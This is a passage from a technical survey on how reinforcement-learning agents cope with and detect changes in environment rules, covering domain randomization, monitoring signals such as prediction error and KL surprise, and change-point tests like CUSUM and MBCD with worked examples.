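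The held-out scores also rest on only five tasks. Pan gives PEARL-DQN a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 60%, which is too narrow because it uses a multiplier meant for large samples. The standard correction for five observations widens it to about 0% to 71%. Pan describes the paper as work in progress, avoids strong claims about rankings, and plans to test more rules. The paper also leaves the exact reward to the accompanying code. The most important gap for this section is that the row for PPO with domain randomization still reads "TBD". For now, TAPE supports the claim that agents which do well on trained rules can fail badly on new ones, but it doesn't provide enough evidence to choose between remedies. It also has no change point, so it doesn't test whether an agent notices a switch.

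### How far the training carries

Experiments by Hamed and colleagues suggest that a training range covering the true dynamics is neither sufficient for a policy to perform well nor always necessary. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) states the usual expectation that such coverage is sufficient. Hamed and colleagues trained three algorithms (PPO, SAC and the model-based TD-MPC2) without randomization and with four widths of randomization, then tested them on shifted physics, with masses 15% to 30% above or below normal and similar shifts in the other parameters.

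The two widest training ranges covered all of these conditions but didn't consistently beat the narrower ranges. On a task where a finger spins an object, the narrowest range did well with all three algorithms, even though every test condition lay outside it. A policy trained on a wide range sees more variants but gets less practice with each. Hamed and colleagues reported only the best training run for each setting, so a typical run would probably do worse.

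In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025) sorted about 500 cars in the simulator Gran Turismo 7 by how unusual they were, trained policies on the most ordinary 80% and tested them on the rest. A memoryless policy completed a lap with 95%, 82% and 100% of the unusual cars on three tracks. Adding a history of recent observations and actions raised this from 82% to 87% on the hardest track but slightly lowered it on the other two. SPARC, which trains the memory to reproduce a summary of the car's properties, reached 98%, 89% and 100%.

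Grooten and colleagues also gave one policy the car's actual properties. On the track where the memoryless policy completed a lap with every unusual car, this policy did so with only 85% of them. So even perfect information about the new rules can hurt a network that has never seen such values in training.

### What it costs

Training on more varied rules requires more experience. The Rubik's cube policy trained for roughly 13,000 years of simulated time over several months, using 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines. OpenAI also found that policies took longer to learn from scratch when the fixed range was wider. More sophisticated methods of generating variants also add running time. In tests by Gilewicz and colleagues, PAIRED took nearly twice as long to run as the simpler methods because it also had to run the antagonist.

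Guarding against a rule change can make an agent perform worse while the rules stay the same. A corridor agent that always uses B to guard against change 1 makes 5.6 extra moves on every trip as long as the change hasn't happened. Published measurements of this loss are hard to find. *GzDRL* (2026) reports that a policy for balancing a pendulum on a quadrotor scored 398 during training with randomized physics, against 428 with fixed physics. When both were later tested under randomized physics, the policy trained with randomization scored 643 and the other scored 440. The gap in training scores can't be attributed to caution alone, because the two policies trained under different conditions. Measuring the loss would require testing both under the original, fixed physics.

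The most serious limitation is that the designer has to think of the variants. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that even the parameter bounds are hard to choose, since they must be wide enough to produce qualitatively different dynamics but not physically impossible ones. No choice of bounds helps with a parameter the designer left out. Environment design has the same limitation, because the generator can only set the free parameters the developer provides. The same would apply to a language-model agent trained on a preset list of tool failures.

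Broad training sometimes helps with conditions the policy never trained on. OpenAI put a rubber glove on the robotic hand, tied some of its fingers together and covered it with a blanket. The policy hadn't trained under any of these conditions, but it still managed several flips and face rotations under each. OpenAI didn't measure how much worse it did than it did normally.

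## Choosing what to monitor for signs of change

No designer can list every variant in advance, so a deployed agent also needs a measurement that changes when the rules change. It can track its reward, its temporal-difference error, the error of its one-step predictions, the disagreement among several learned models, or the surprise in a world model's internal state.

| Signal | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
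|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Records of normal episodes | Changes that lower the score | Changes that have not cost anything yet |
| Temporal-difference error | A learned value function | Changes in the expected return | Little with frozen weights, but learning also moves it |
| One-step prediction error | A model of the next observation | Changed dynamics or sensors, often at once | Changes in reward alone, unless the model also predicts reward |
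| Ensemble disagreement | Several such models | Unfamiliar states | New outcomes in familiar states |
| Latent surprise | A world model | Observations that contradict recent history | Familiar outcomes becoming more common, if checked one step at a time |

An agent that stores explicit rules can also watch for outcomes that those rules forbid. None of these signals reveals a change the agent never encounters, such as corridor B becoming shorter when the agent always uses corridor A.

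### Reward

Reward is the easiest signal to monitor, and it measures what the operator cares about. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) monitor a trained agent through its rewards alone, without a model of its environment. Their test needs only a set of reference episodes. They used up to 10,000, but found that 300 gave reasonable results on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task.

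Standard tests are hard to apply to rewards within an episode because the rewards depend on one another. In HalfCheetah, the correlations last for hundreds of steps and the variance changes as the episode goes on, whereas the tests assume independent draws from a single distribution. One workaround is to treat each whole episode as one data point, but then no alarm can come before the episode ends.

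Greenberg and Mannor instead weight the reward at each step, using the statistic s = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹X, where X is the list of rewards, Σ is their covariance matrix and 1 is a vector of ones. Less noisy steps tend to get larger weights. If an episode has two independent rewards with variances 1 and 9, their weights are 1 and 1/9. If both rewards then fall by ε, the plain sum falls by 0.63ε of its standard deviations and the weighted sum by 1.05ε of its own. The test can also run partway through an episode.

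Even an ideal test can't detect a drop in reward before it happens. After change 1, the corridor agent's reward is still −1 at every step, and only the length of the trip changes. Under the old rules, about one trip in 450 takes more than 15 moves, so a monitor that tracks only reward might reasonably wait until a trip passes 15 moves before signaling a change. A monitor that tracks position gets evidence at the first failed move.

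Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, do not monitor reward for signs of change. When rewards are sparse, the agent may take many actions between them, and by the time the score falls it may be too late to recover.

Sometimes, though, reward is the quickest signal. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) uses a version of the spacecraft-landing task LunarLander in which the target switches between two pads. The target pad changes colour, but the agent's observations don't include colour. The agent also receives shaping rewards, which are small rewards for progress at each step, and these depend on the target's position. Its reward therefore provides evidence of the switch fairly quickly, while a model that predicted only the next observation could miss it.

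### Temporal-difference error

The temporal-difference (TD) error compares the value of a state with the value the agent would assign after seeing one more step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the estimated return from state s. Many agents compute it anyway in order to learn. In corridor A, each remaining cell is worth −1.11. A successful move gives δ = −1 + 1.11 = 0.11 and a failed one gives δ = −1, and at a success rate of 0.9 these average to zero. After change 1 the average drops to −0.44.

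Learning also changes this signal. Early in training, δ is often large because V is still wrong, even though no rule has changed. The average returns to zero once the agent has learned that each cell now takes two moves, while the new rule is still in force.

*Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* criticises TD error because it reflects both changes in the environment and updates to the agent's own policy. After the agent adapts, old transitions often have larger errors than new ones. The paper's method, DEER, monitors reward instead. It trains a small classifier to distinguish reward sequences in one window of time from those in the next, and flags a change if the classifier separates them well enough.

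Monitoring reward sequences removes the direct dependence on the value function V, but the argument for it assumes a fixed policy, and an agent that is still improving changes its own rewards. TD error is a much cleaner signal when the weights are frozen than it is during training.

### Prediction error and noise

A model that predicts the next observation can reveal a change before it affects the score, but the model's raw error also includes noise. Suppose the building has a corridor C where moves have always succeeded half the time. Even a perfect model will mispredict half the moves there. In A, a model that always predicts success is wrong on one move in ten before change 1 and one in two afterward. An error rate of one in two is therefore a clear sign of change in A, but normal in C.

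The usual remedy is to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, which more data won't remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not having seen enough data. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, address both with the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), which later work uses as a baseline. It works as follows:

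1. For each feature of the observation, a network with memory learns a distribution over the next value, given the past values. This accounts for aleatoric uncertainty.
2. Five such models, trained from different starting points and with different settings, form an ensemble. This is meant to cover epistemic uncertainty.
3. Each model draws eight samples of the next observation, and the anomaly score is the average distance between the 40 samples and what actually happened.
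4. CUSUM, a test that adds up deviations over time, turns the scores into alarms.

Step 3 reintroduces some of the noise. Suppose each sample from a perfect model of the corridor scores 1 if it disagrees with the outcome and 0 otherwise. Corridor A then averages 0.18 under the old rules and 0.5 after change 1, but corridor C averages 0.5 without any change. RIQN also takes only past observations as input, not actions, so a change in the agent's policy could look like a change in the environment.

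Danesh and Fern tested RIQN and three simpler predictors on seven simulated control tasks, with sensor faults and changes in dynamics. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen altered step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 0.5. Averaged over the four predictors, AUC was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults but only 0.77 to 0.83 for changes in dynamics.

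The changes in dynamics also lowered reward more than the sensor faults did. In LunarLander, the policy's average reward fell from 214 to between 124 and 186 under sensor faults, and to between 81 and 118 under changed dynamics.

Danesh and Fern acknowledge that false alarms occurred on roughly 10% of normal steps. This makes RIQN's short average detection delays, about 3 to 7 steps, less impressive, because if false alarms are spread evenly, one would occur about every ten steps even without a change.

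Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead made slow sensor drift easier to detect, because small errors had time to grow, but it made a sudden sensor shutdown harder to detect. A prediction 20 steps ahead also can't be checked for 20 steps, which sets a minimum delay.

Averaging over sensors can also hide a change. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, monitor a world model's errors in predicting both observations and reward. They argue that reward can be sparse or late, and that observations alone don't show whether a change affects the task.

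Their test on a one-tenth-scale car supports monitoring both reward and observation error. When they moved the agent from simulation to the real car, the observation error surged at once and the reward fell soon after. When they later put socks on the rear wheels to reduce grip, the reward fell by about 20%, but the averaged observation error stayed low. The error in the car's angular velocity jumped, but averaging it with the errors in other variables probably hid the change. If one of ten equally noisy variables has five times its normal error, the average rises to only 1.4 times normal.

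### Disagreement among models

Another approach is to measure how much the predictions of several models disagree, without comparing them to the outcome. Models trained on the same data from different starting points tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to differ elsewhere. Disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty more directly than prediction error does, because it doesn't count noise as error. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) compared three uncertainty methods and found that ensembles were best at detecting altered physics and corrupted observations.

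But disagreement depends only on the state and action given to the models. After change 1, the corridor agent still walks through familiar cells, so every model still predicts a 90% success rate, which is now wrong. Disagreement rises only if the new rule pushes the agent into unfamiliar states.

### The KL bound

A world model such as DreamerV2 compresses each image into a latent state, z, which is a short code for what is happening. It predicts z from the agent's history and then revises the prediction once the image arrives. Bayesian surprise is the size of that revision, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

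KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(z) ln(P(z)/Q(z)).

This is zero when P and Q are identical, and it grows when P gives high probability to something Q considered unlikely.

Surprise alone has a similar weakness to raw prediction error. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) reports that surprise grows in proportion to the noise added to the observations. A fixed threshold would also need tuning, which Zollicoffer and colleagues argue requires some idea of the changes to come. They instead use the world model to set the threshold at each step.

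Their method compares four estimates of z. The full estimate, p(z | h, x), uses both the history h and the current image x. The other three leave out the image, the history, or both, with h₀ standing for an empty history. Under normal conditions, they expect that

KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)].

The left side is the surprise, or how far the image moves the estimate from what history predicted. On the right, the first term is the distance from the full estimate to a guess made with no information, and the second is the distance from the full estimate to one made from the image alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the average of ln[p(z | h₀, x) / p(z | h₀)] under the full estimate. This measures how much the image alone improves on the guess made with no information.

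The alarm therefore sounds when the image disagrees with the history by more than the amount of information the image provides by itself. In a made-up example, the agent has just used its key, and z is either "door open" or "door closed". Each percentage is the probability that the door is open.

| Situation | History and image | History only | Image only | Neither | Left side | Right side | Alarm |
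|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door opens | 99% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 0.07 | 0.46 | No |
| Door stays shut | 1% | 90% | 20% | 50% | 2.22 | 0.46 | Yes |
| Image is misleading without history | 60% | 90% | 5% | 50% | 0.31 | −1.12 | Yes |

In the last row, the image alone is worse than a blind guess, so the right side is negative. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the inequality fails whatever the surprise is.

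The inequality avoids a hand-set threshold, but it can fail even when no rule has changed. Zollicoffer and colleagues derive it by assuming that the world model is correctly specified and that training has driven its surprise to zero. They also note that KL divergence isn't a true distance, since the divergence from P to R can be larger than the sum of the divergences from P to Q and from Q to R. They describe the inequality as a useful approximation.

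The bound also checks each step on its own, which limits what it can detect. Suppose the image reveals exactly which of the 25 cells in corridors A and B the agent is in, and the blind guess treats them all as equally likely. The right side is then ln 25 ≈ 3.2. A failed move in A had a 10% chance based on history, so its surprise is ln 10 ≈ 2.3, which is below 3.2 and raises no alarm. After change 1, failures are five times as common, but each still scores 2.3. In this idealised case, the bound would never detect the change, but the average surprise per move would, since it rises from 0.33 to 1.20.

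### How the bound performed

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world with a locked door, four Atari games and four simulated control tasks. They altered each environment in several ways and recorded 300 episodes per altered version without retraining the policy, though an appendix instead describes 50,000 steps per version. They tested the bound against RIQN and PP-MARE, their own simpler method, which compares the images the world model reconstructs before and after it receives the real one. They tuned the settings of both RIQN and PP-MARE.

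The bound's clearest advantage was its low false positive rate, which was at most 0.01 in every unaltered environment, while RIQN's averaged 0.28 in the control tasks and 0.31 in Atari. If these rates are per step, which the paper doesn't specify, even 0.01 could mean ten false alarms in an episode of 1,000 steps.

Some of the Atari changes are versions of those that ruined the policies Blüml and colleagues tested. When the monkeys disappeared from Kangaroo, the bound raised an alarm after about one step on average, and RIQN after 93. When the cars froze in Freeway, both methods took less than a step on average. When one of the boxer's arms stopped working, the bound took 53 steps and RIQN took 348.

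Results on the control tasks were less one-sided. RIQN detected the change faster in 12 of the 24 altered versions, including five of the six for Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. But its false positive rate in Cartpole was as high as 68%, and a detector that raises so many alarms will usually raise one soon after a real change. RIQN may also have been at a disadvantage because Zollicoffer and colleagues ran these tasks from images, whereas Danesh and Fern had tested it on 4 to 28 numbers per step.

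The bound's weakest results came from Quadruped, a four-legged running task, when the joints became harder to move. Its AUC was 0.512 for the smaller change and 0.507 for the larger one, which is essentially chance, and its average delays were 90 and 113 steps. RIQN's AUCs were lower, at 0.426 and 0.489. The paper doesn't explain the failure, but stiffer joints may change the running motion without making any single image look unlikely, which is hard for a step-by-step test to catch.

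Zollicoffer and colleagues also checked whether the policy's uncertainty, measured by how random its choice of action was, could serve as a warning. This uncertainty was only weakly related to the world model's surprise, so evidently an agent's policy can have low uncertainty while its world model is failing.

### When the agent has seen too little

A world model learns only from the observations its policy collects. In the fake-goal test, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal in the grid world and counted a detection as correct if it flagged contact with the fake goal. During training, the agent had always walked from the left side of the map, through the door, to the goal on the right. It had rarely looked back through the door, so the detector also flagged that view as new, even though it was unrelated to the change.

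The bound's accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.46 for PP-MARE and 0.21 for RIQN. When Zollicoffer and colleagues trained the agent from both sides of the door, the bound's accuracy rose to 0.91. A detector that does badly may therefore need more varied training data rather than a better formula. This fix was easy because they knew which view was missing, which they wouldn't know if the change were unforeseen.

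### Which signals catch which changes

Each method so far did best in some tests and badly in others, so it is useful to compare many detectors on the same changes. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of injected anomaly, using one trained DQN policy in LunarLander. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps and tested them on 20 altered runs per anomaly, with each anomaly starting at step 166.

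Mittag and colleagues' most useful contribution may be how they evaluate detectors. A lander near the ground behaves differently from one high above it, so a detector's score can drift during a normal flight. To measure this, they took unaltered runs and labelled everything after step 166 as anomalous. A detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar trajectories separate, got an AUC of 0.81 on this test, although nothing had changed.

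They therefore use matched-time scoring, which compares scores after the change with scores from clean runs at the same time steps. The Lyapunov detector would otherwise have looked like one of the best, but this correction cut its average AUC on the real anomalies from 0.90 to 0.54.

The table shows the detector with the highest matched-time AUC for each anomaly. A delay of 334 steps, the maximum, means that the detector never raised an alarm.

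| Anomaly | Best detector | AUC | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Engine command sticks | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45.3 |
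| Every movement scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movement scaled up only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Gradual scaling of movement | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

The time-series detector computes statistics such as the mean and variance over a short window of recent readings, so it does well when a sensor starts behaving oddly. The density estimate flags readings that were rare in normal runs. It did best on the stuck engine, but Mittag and colleagues caution that it doesn't identify the fault itself. It detects the unusual states that the stuck engine sends the lander into.

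PEDM, a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, predicts the next state from the current state and the action. It performed best on all three changes to how the lander moves. PEDM uses the distance to the nearest sample, whereas RIQN averages the distance to its samples. Given enough samples, PEDM gives a noisy but familiar outcome a low score. In the corridor, this would prevent false alarms in C but make change 1 hard to detect, because failed moves were already familiar.

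PEDM was also slow, with an average delay of 272 steps across the nine anomalies. Its alarm threshold was the highest score it gave to any held-out normal transition, and most altered steps scored below that. When every movement was scaled up, the time-series detector had a slightly lower AUC than PEDM, at 0.899, but raised its alarm after 27 steps compared with PEDM's 297, so an operator choosing by AUC alone would have picked the slower detector.

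Ensemble disagreement averaged 0.72 and never ranked first, which is consistent with its inability to detect new outcomes in familiar states. CUSUM is designed to detect lasting shifts, but it averaged 0.495, about the same as guessing. Delayed observations were hard for every detector to identify because each reading is normal but arrives late.

The size of a change matters as much for detection as its type. When Mittag and colleagues increased the lander's movement per step by 15%, PEDM's AUC was 0.61, compared with 0.93 when they increased it by 120%. A claim that a detector "catches changes in dynamics" therefore means little without the size of the change.

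The results come from one policy in one environment, with eight numbers per observation. Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration of the framework, not as a general ranking. The eight detectors don't include the KL bound or a dedicated TD-error monitor. Five of the nine anomalies were edits to recorded runs, so the policy couldn't react to the fault and make it more or less visible. The detectors' ranking could easily change for an agent that plays from images, where density estimates in particular are much harder to fit.

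## Setting an alarm that is fast without being false

Monitoring signals are noisy, so a detector also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. In corridor A, one move in ten fails even under the old rules, so raising an alarm at every failed move would cause about one false alarm per trip. The detector instead has to add up evidence over many moves.

The standard way to detect a change quickly while limiting false alarms is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. RIQN uses it to turn its anomaly scores into alarms.

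### From a likelihood ratio to an alarm

Let f₀(x) be the probability of outcome x under the old rules and f₁(x) its probability under the new ones. CUSUM scores each outcome by the log-likelihood ratio

Z = ln[f₁(x) / f₀(x)],

which is positive if x is more likely under the new rules. For change 1, a failed move scores ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.609 and a successful one scores ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.588. The average score per move is −0.368 before the change and 0.511 after it.

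If the rules changed right after move k, the evidence for the change would be the sum of the scores from move k + 1 onwards. Since k is unknown, CUSUM uses whichever k gives the largest sum:

Wₙ = max over k of (Zₖ₊₁ + … + Zₙ).

The sum is zero if k = n. The best starting point is either the same as it was one move ago or the present moment, so the detector only has to store one number:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ), with W₀ = 0.

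It raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold, a. Without the floor at zero, 1,000 ordinary moves would lower the total to about −368, and after the change the agent would need about 720 moves just to get back to zero.

Suppose the first moves after change 1 are fail, success, fail, fail, success, success, fail, success, fail, success, fail, fail. Starting from zero, W goes through 1.61, 1.02, 2.63, 4.24, 3.65, 3.07, 4.67, 4.09, 5.70, 5.11 and 6.72, then reaches 8.33 on the twelfth move, which sets off an alarm with a threshold of ln 1000 ≈ 6.91. W climbs 0.511 per move on average after the change, so the average delay is about 6.91/0.511 ≈ 14 moves, less than one trip through A under the new rules.

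This threshold also guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least 1,000 moves, or about 90 trips. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain why, following a 1971 proof by the statistician Gary Lorden. If the rules never change, a test that adds up scores from one fixed move has at most a 1/1000 probability of ever reaching the threshold of ln 1000. CUSUM is equivalent to starting such a test at every move and raising an alarm as soon as any of them reaches the threshold. Lorden proved that the mean time until this happens is at least 1,000 moves.

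In this example the true mean time to a false alarm is several thousand moves, partly because the total usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. But a false alarm can still come early even when the mean is long. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) notes that for high thresholds the time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed. If the mean were 1,000 moves, there would be about a 10% chance of a false alarm within the first 100.

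### The price of fewer false alarms

To guarantee a mean time to false alarm of at least γ moves, the designer sets a = ln γ. The delay is then roughly

delay ≈ ln γ / I,

where I is the average score per observation after the change. This is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one, or 0.511 here.

| Guaranteed mean time to false alarm | Threshold | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
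| 1,000 moves | 6.91 | 14 moves |
| 1 million moves | 13.82 | 27 moves |
| 1 billion moves | 20.72 | 41 moves |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer therefore adds only 13 or 14 moves to the delay, which is usually worthwhile in the corridor. After change 1, staying in A wastes 3.3 moves per 20-move trip, so the extra delay wastes about 2.3 moves per change. A false alarm wastes 5.6 moves if it sends the agent through B just once.

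Small changes take much longer to detect. If the success rate in A falls from 0.9 to 0.8, I is only 0.044, and even a test designed for this change would take about 156 moves at the 1,000-move setting.

### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

Let T be the time of the alarm and ν the last step under the old rules. Write E_ν for the average when the change follows step ν, and E_∞ for the average when no change ever happens. Lorden considered every test with E_∞[T] ≥ γ and judged each by its worst average delay:

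D(T) = sup_ν ess sup E_ν[(T − ν)⁺ | X₁, …, X_ν].

The brackets with a plus sign count a negative delay as zero. The two suprema pick the worst possible change point and the least helpful history before it, ignoring histories that have zero probability. Lorden proved that, as γ grows,

smallest possible D(T) = (ln γ / I)(1 + o(1)),

where o(1) stands for a term that shrinks to zero. CUSUM with a = ln γ achieves this, so for rare false alarms no test has a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay.

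George Moustakides strengthened the result in 1986 by proving that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for any γ ≥ 1, as *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) reports. Moshe Pollak proposed a less pessimistic criterion, sup_ν E_ν[T − ν | T > ν], which averages over the possible histories instead of taking the worst. Tze Leung Lai showed that the same lower limit applies to Pollak's criterion, and CUSUM also reaches this limit as false alarms become rare.

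These results assume that the observations are independent, that the designer knows both f₀ and f₁, and that the change is permanent. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* warns that the criteria may be unsuitable for a brief change if detecting it after it ends is not useful.

The choice of f₁ also determines which changes trigger the alarm. The corridor test is designed for a success rate of 50%, but W tends to rise at any rate below about 73%. At rates between 60% and 73%, the test would tend to raise an alarm even though A is still the better corridor.

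### When the new distribution is unknown

The Page-Hinkley test doesn't need f₁. It tracks how far a signal has risen above its usual average. Let xᵢ be 1 for a failed move and 0 for a successful one, and let x̄ᵢ be the average up to move i. The test computes

mₙ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − δ),

and raises an alarm when mₙ exceeds its lowest value so far by λ. The tolerance δ keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. A version with the signs reversed detects a fall.

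Page-Hinkley is related to CUSUM. If the average stays at 0.1, setting δ = 0.168 and λ = 3.14 gives the same test as in the corridor example above, with every score divided by 2.197. Instead of fully describing the new rules, the designer chooses how large a rise to tolerate. But for an arbitrary signal, λ doesn't correspond to a known false-alarm rate, so the designer has to calibrate it on normal data. The running average also gradually includes data from after the change, which makes a small change harder to detect.

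Xie and colleagues describe another approach, the generalized likelihood ratio, which searches over possible new distributions and possible change points. It generally can't work by updating a single stored number, as CUSUM does, so practical versions search only a recent window of data.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead keep a probability for every possible run length, r, which is the number of observations since the last change. At each step, a run either continues or ends:

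- Continue: P(rₜ = r + 1, x₁:ₜ) = P(rₜ₋₁ = r, x₁:ₜ₋₁) · π⁽ʳ⁾ · (1 − H)
- End: P(rₜ = 0, x₁:ₜ) = Σᵣ P(rₜ₋₁ = r, x₁:ₜ₋₁) · π⁽ʳ⁾ · H

Here x₁:ₜ means all the data so far, and π⁽ʳ⁾ is the probability of the latest observation given only the data from the current run. The hazard, H, is the prior probability of a change at each step. Dividing by the total over all run lengths turns the results into probabilities.

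For example, suppose the corridor agent has made 100 moves under the current rules, 90 of them successful, and then fails five times in a row. Before seeing any data, the method treats every success rate as equally likely. The five failures then have a probability of about 0.00003 if the old run continues and 1/6 if a new run began just before them, so they are about 5,600 times as likely under the new run. If H = 1/1000, the odds favour the new run by about 5.6 to 1. After only three failures, they favour the old run by about 6 to 1.

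The designer doesn't need to know the new success rate in advance, but must choose H and a prior over possible rules. Because the method outputs probabilities, the designer must also decide how high the probability of a recent change must be to trigger an alarm. The exact version needs more computation at each step as the data accumulate. To limit this, Adams and MacKay suggest dropping run lengths whose combined probability is below a small threshold, such as 10⁻⁴.

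They demonstrated the method on measurements from a well, stock returns and coal-mining disasters, but didn't report false-alarm rates or delays. They assume that observations within a run are independent and that each run's parameters are unrelated to those of earlier runs. If an old rule returns, the method therefore has to relearn it. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) applied the method to rewards in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.

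### Which assumptions fail in reinforcement learning

Observations in reinforcement learning are rarely independent. Suppose a faulty logger records every corridor move twice, and the detector treats the copies as independent. Every score doubles, which has the same effect as halving the threshold. The guaranteed mean time to false alarm then falls from 1,000 moves to about 32. Real correlations are usually weaker, but they can also make a short streak of bad luck look like strong evidence of a rule change.

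Lai's extension of CUSUM handles dependent data by scoring each observation given all earlier ones. In an MDP, a detector can do this by comparing P₁(s′ | s, a) with P₀(s′ | s, a), if the agent sees the full state and both models are accurate. If a learned model is consistently wrong in one region, its errors there will be correlated and can trigger an alarm even when no rule has changed.

The agent's actions also determine how much evidence it gets. If only a tenth of its moves are in corridor A, W rises a tenth as fast per move after change 1, and the delay grows from about 14 moves to 135. If the agent never enters the changed corridor, I = 0 and no threshold will help. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) calls this an information-theoretic failure of passive detection.

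Finally, while the policy is still learning, the signal shifts with it, so there is no fixed f₀ to test against.

### MBCD: one model for each set of rules

*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) presents a CUSUM detector built around learned world models. The method, Model-Based RL Context Detection (MBCD), stores a separate model and policy for each context, meaning each set of rules it identifies. Each model is an ensemble of five neural networks that predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward.

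For every stored context k, MBCD updates

Wₖ ← max(0, Wₖ + ln[pₖ(y | s, a) / p_current(y | s, a)]),

where y is the next state and reward that the agent observed. If the score of a stored context passes the threshold h, MBCD switches to that context's model and policy. A further score, W_new, tests whether none of the stored models fits. If W_new is the highest score above h, MBCD creates a new model and starts its policy as a copy of the previous one.

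To compute W_new, MBCD needs a likelihood for rules it has never seen. It uses a made-up rival whose prediction misses the observation by δ standard deviations. If that applies to each of the d predicted numbers, one step adds

½(Σ zᵢ² − dδ²),

where zᵢ is the current model's error on number i, in standard deviations. On the Half-Cheetah running task, d is 18 and Alegre and colleagues set δ = 2 and h = 100. With an accurate model, the errors average about one standard deviation and each step subtracts about 27. If every error rises to three, each step adds 45 and the alarm sounds on the third step. The threshold looks enormous next to the corridor's 6.91, but each step also provides far more evidence.

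In theory, h = 100 corresponds to less than one false alarm in 10⁴³ steps, but this figure shouldn't be taken literally because Lorden's guarantee requires two fixed distributions. The distribution MBCD uses for new rules changes with each observation, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover W_new. The stored models are also estimates, so Alegre and colleagues start the detector only after a warm-up period, which lasts until the ensemble's members agree closely enough.

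Alegre and colleagues tested MBCD on Half-Cheetah with a headwind, faulty joints and changes to the target speed. The scores crossed the threshold within a few steps of a change, and when earlier conditions returned, MBCD reused the stored models. But in the headwind, MBCD kept using its default model. They explain that the wind barely altered the dynamics and reduced reward only slightly in the long run. Missing this change may be reasonable, since δ is meant to exclude small changes, but MBCD still did not separate every context they created.

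In one test, the context changed every 25 steps after initial training. MBCD's total reward stayed close to that of an oracle that had the best policy for every context and knew about each change immediately. In another test, a different joint stopped working every 100 steps. After each method had trained for 60,000 steps, MBCD scored higher than two meta-learning methods, GrBAL and ReBAL, although its results varied more. In a maze with conditions unlike those in training, MBCD adapted after a short drop in performance, while both meta-learning methods did poorly.

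The paper presents these results mainly as reward curves and plots of W, averaged over 7 or 20 training runs. It doesn't tabulate detection delays or false alarms, so the evidence that MBCD increases an agent's reward is stronger than the evidence about its false-alarm rate.

### Detecting change while the policy is learning

*Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri, 2020) presents NSD-RL, a detector designed to work without a world model while the agent's policy is still changing. It compares returns from two learning iterations that are 10 iterations apart, with 100 episodes in each. The policy changes slightly between the two, so their average returns could differ even if the rules are the same.

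NSD-RL corrects for this with importance sampling. It picks a third policy close to both and gives more weight to rewards that followed actions this policy would be more likely to take. Both batches then give estimates of the same policy's return, and without a rule change the two estimates should agree on average. A bootstrap test checks whether they do by repeatedly resampling the data. The detector adds 1 to a running total if the test finds a difference and subtracts 1 if it doesn't, with a floor at zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 3.

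Each test has a 5% false positive rate, so if the tests are independent, a false alarm should occur about once every 8,000 tests.

Canonaco and colleagues tested NSD-RL on two simple control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and driving a car out of a valley. They gradually distorted a velocity reading and ran each setting 50 times. NSD-RL never missed the change or raised a false alarm, and its average delay was between 3.7 and 4.8 iterations. On the pendulum, where an episode lasts up to 200 steps, that is roughly 75,000 to 95,000 steps. Most of this delay comes from waiting for whole batches of episodes, so the detector is poorly suited to an agent that must react within an episode.

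The perfect error rates are less impressive than they look because each run included only about 20 tests before the change, or about 1,000 across 50 runs. At a rate of one false alarm per 8,000 tests, 1,000 tests would most likely produce none.

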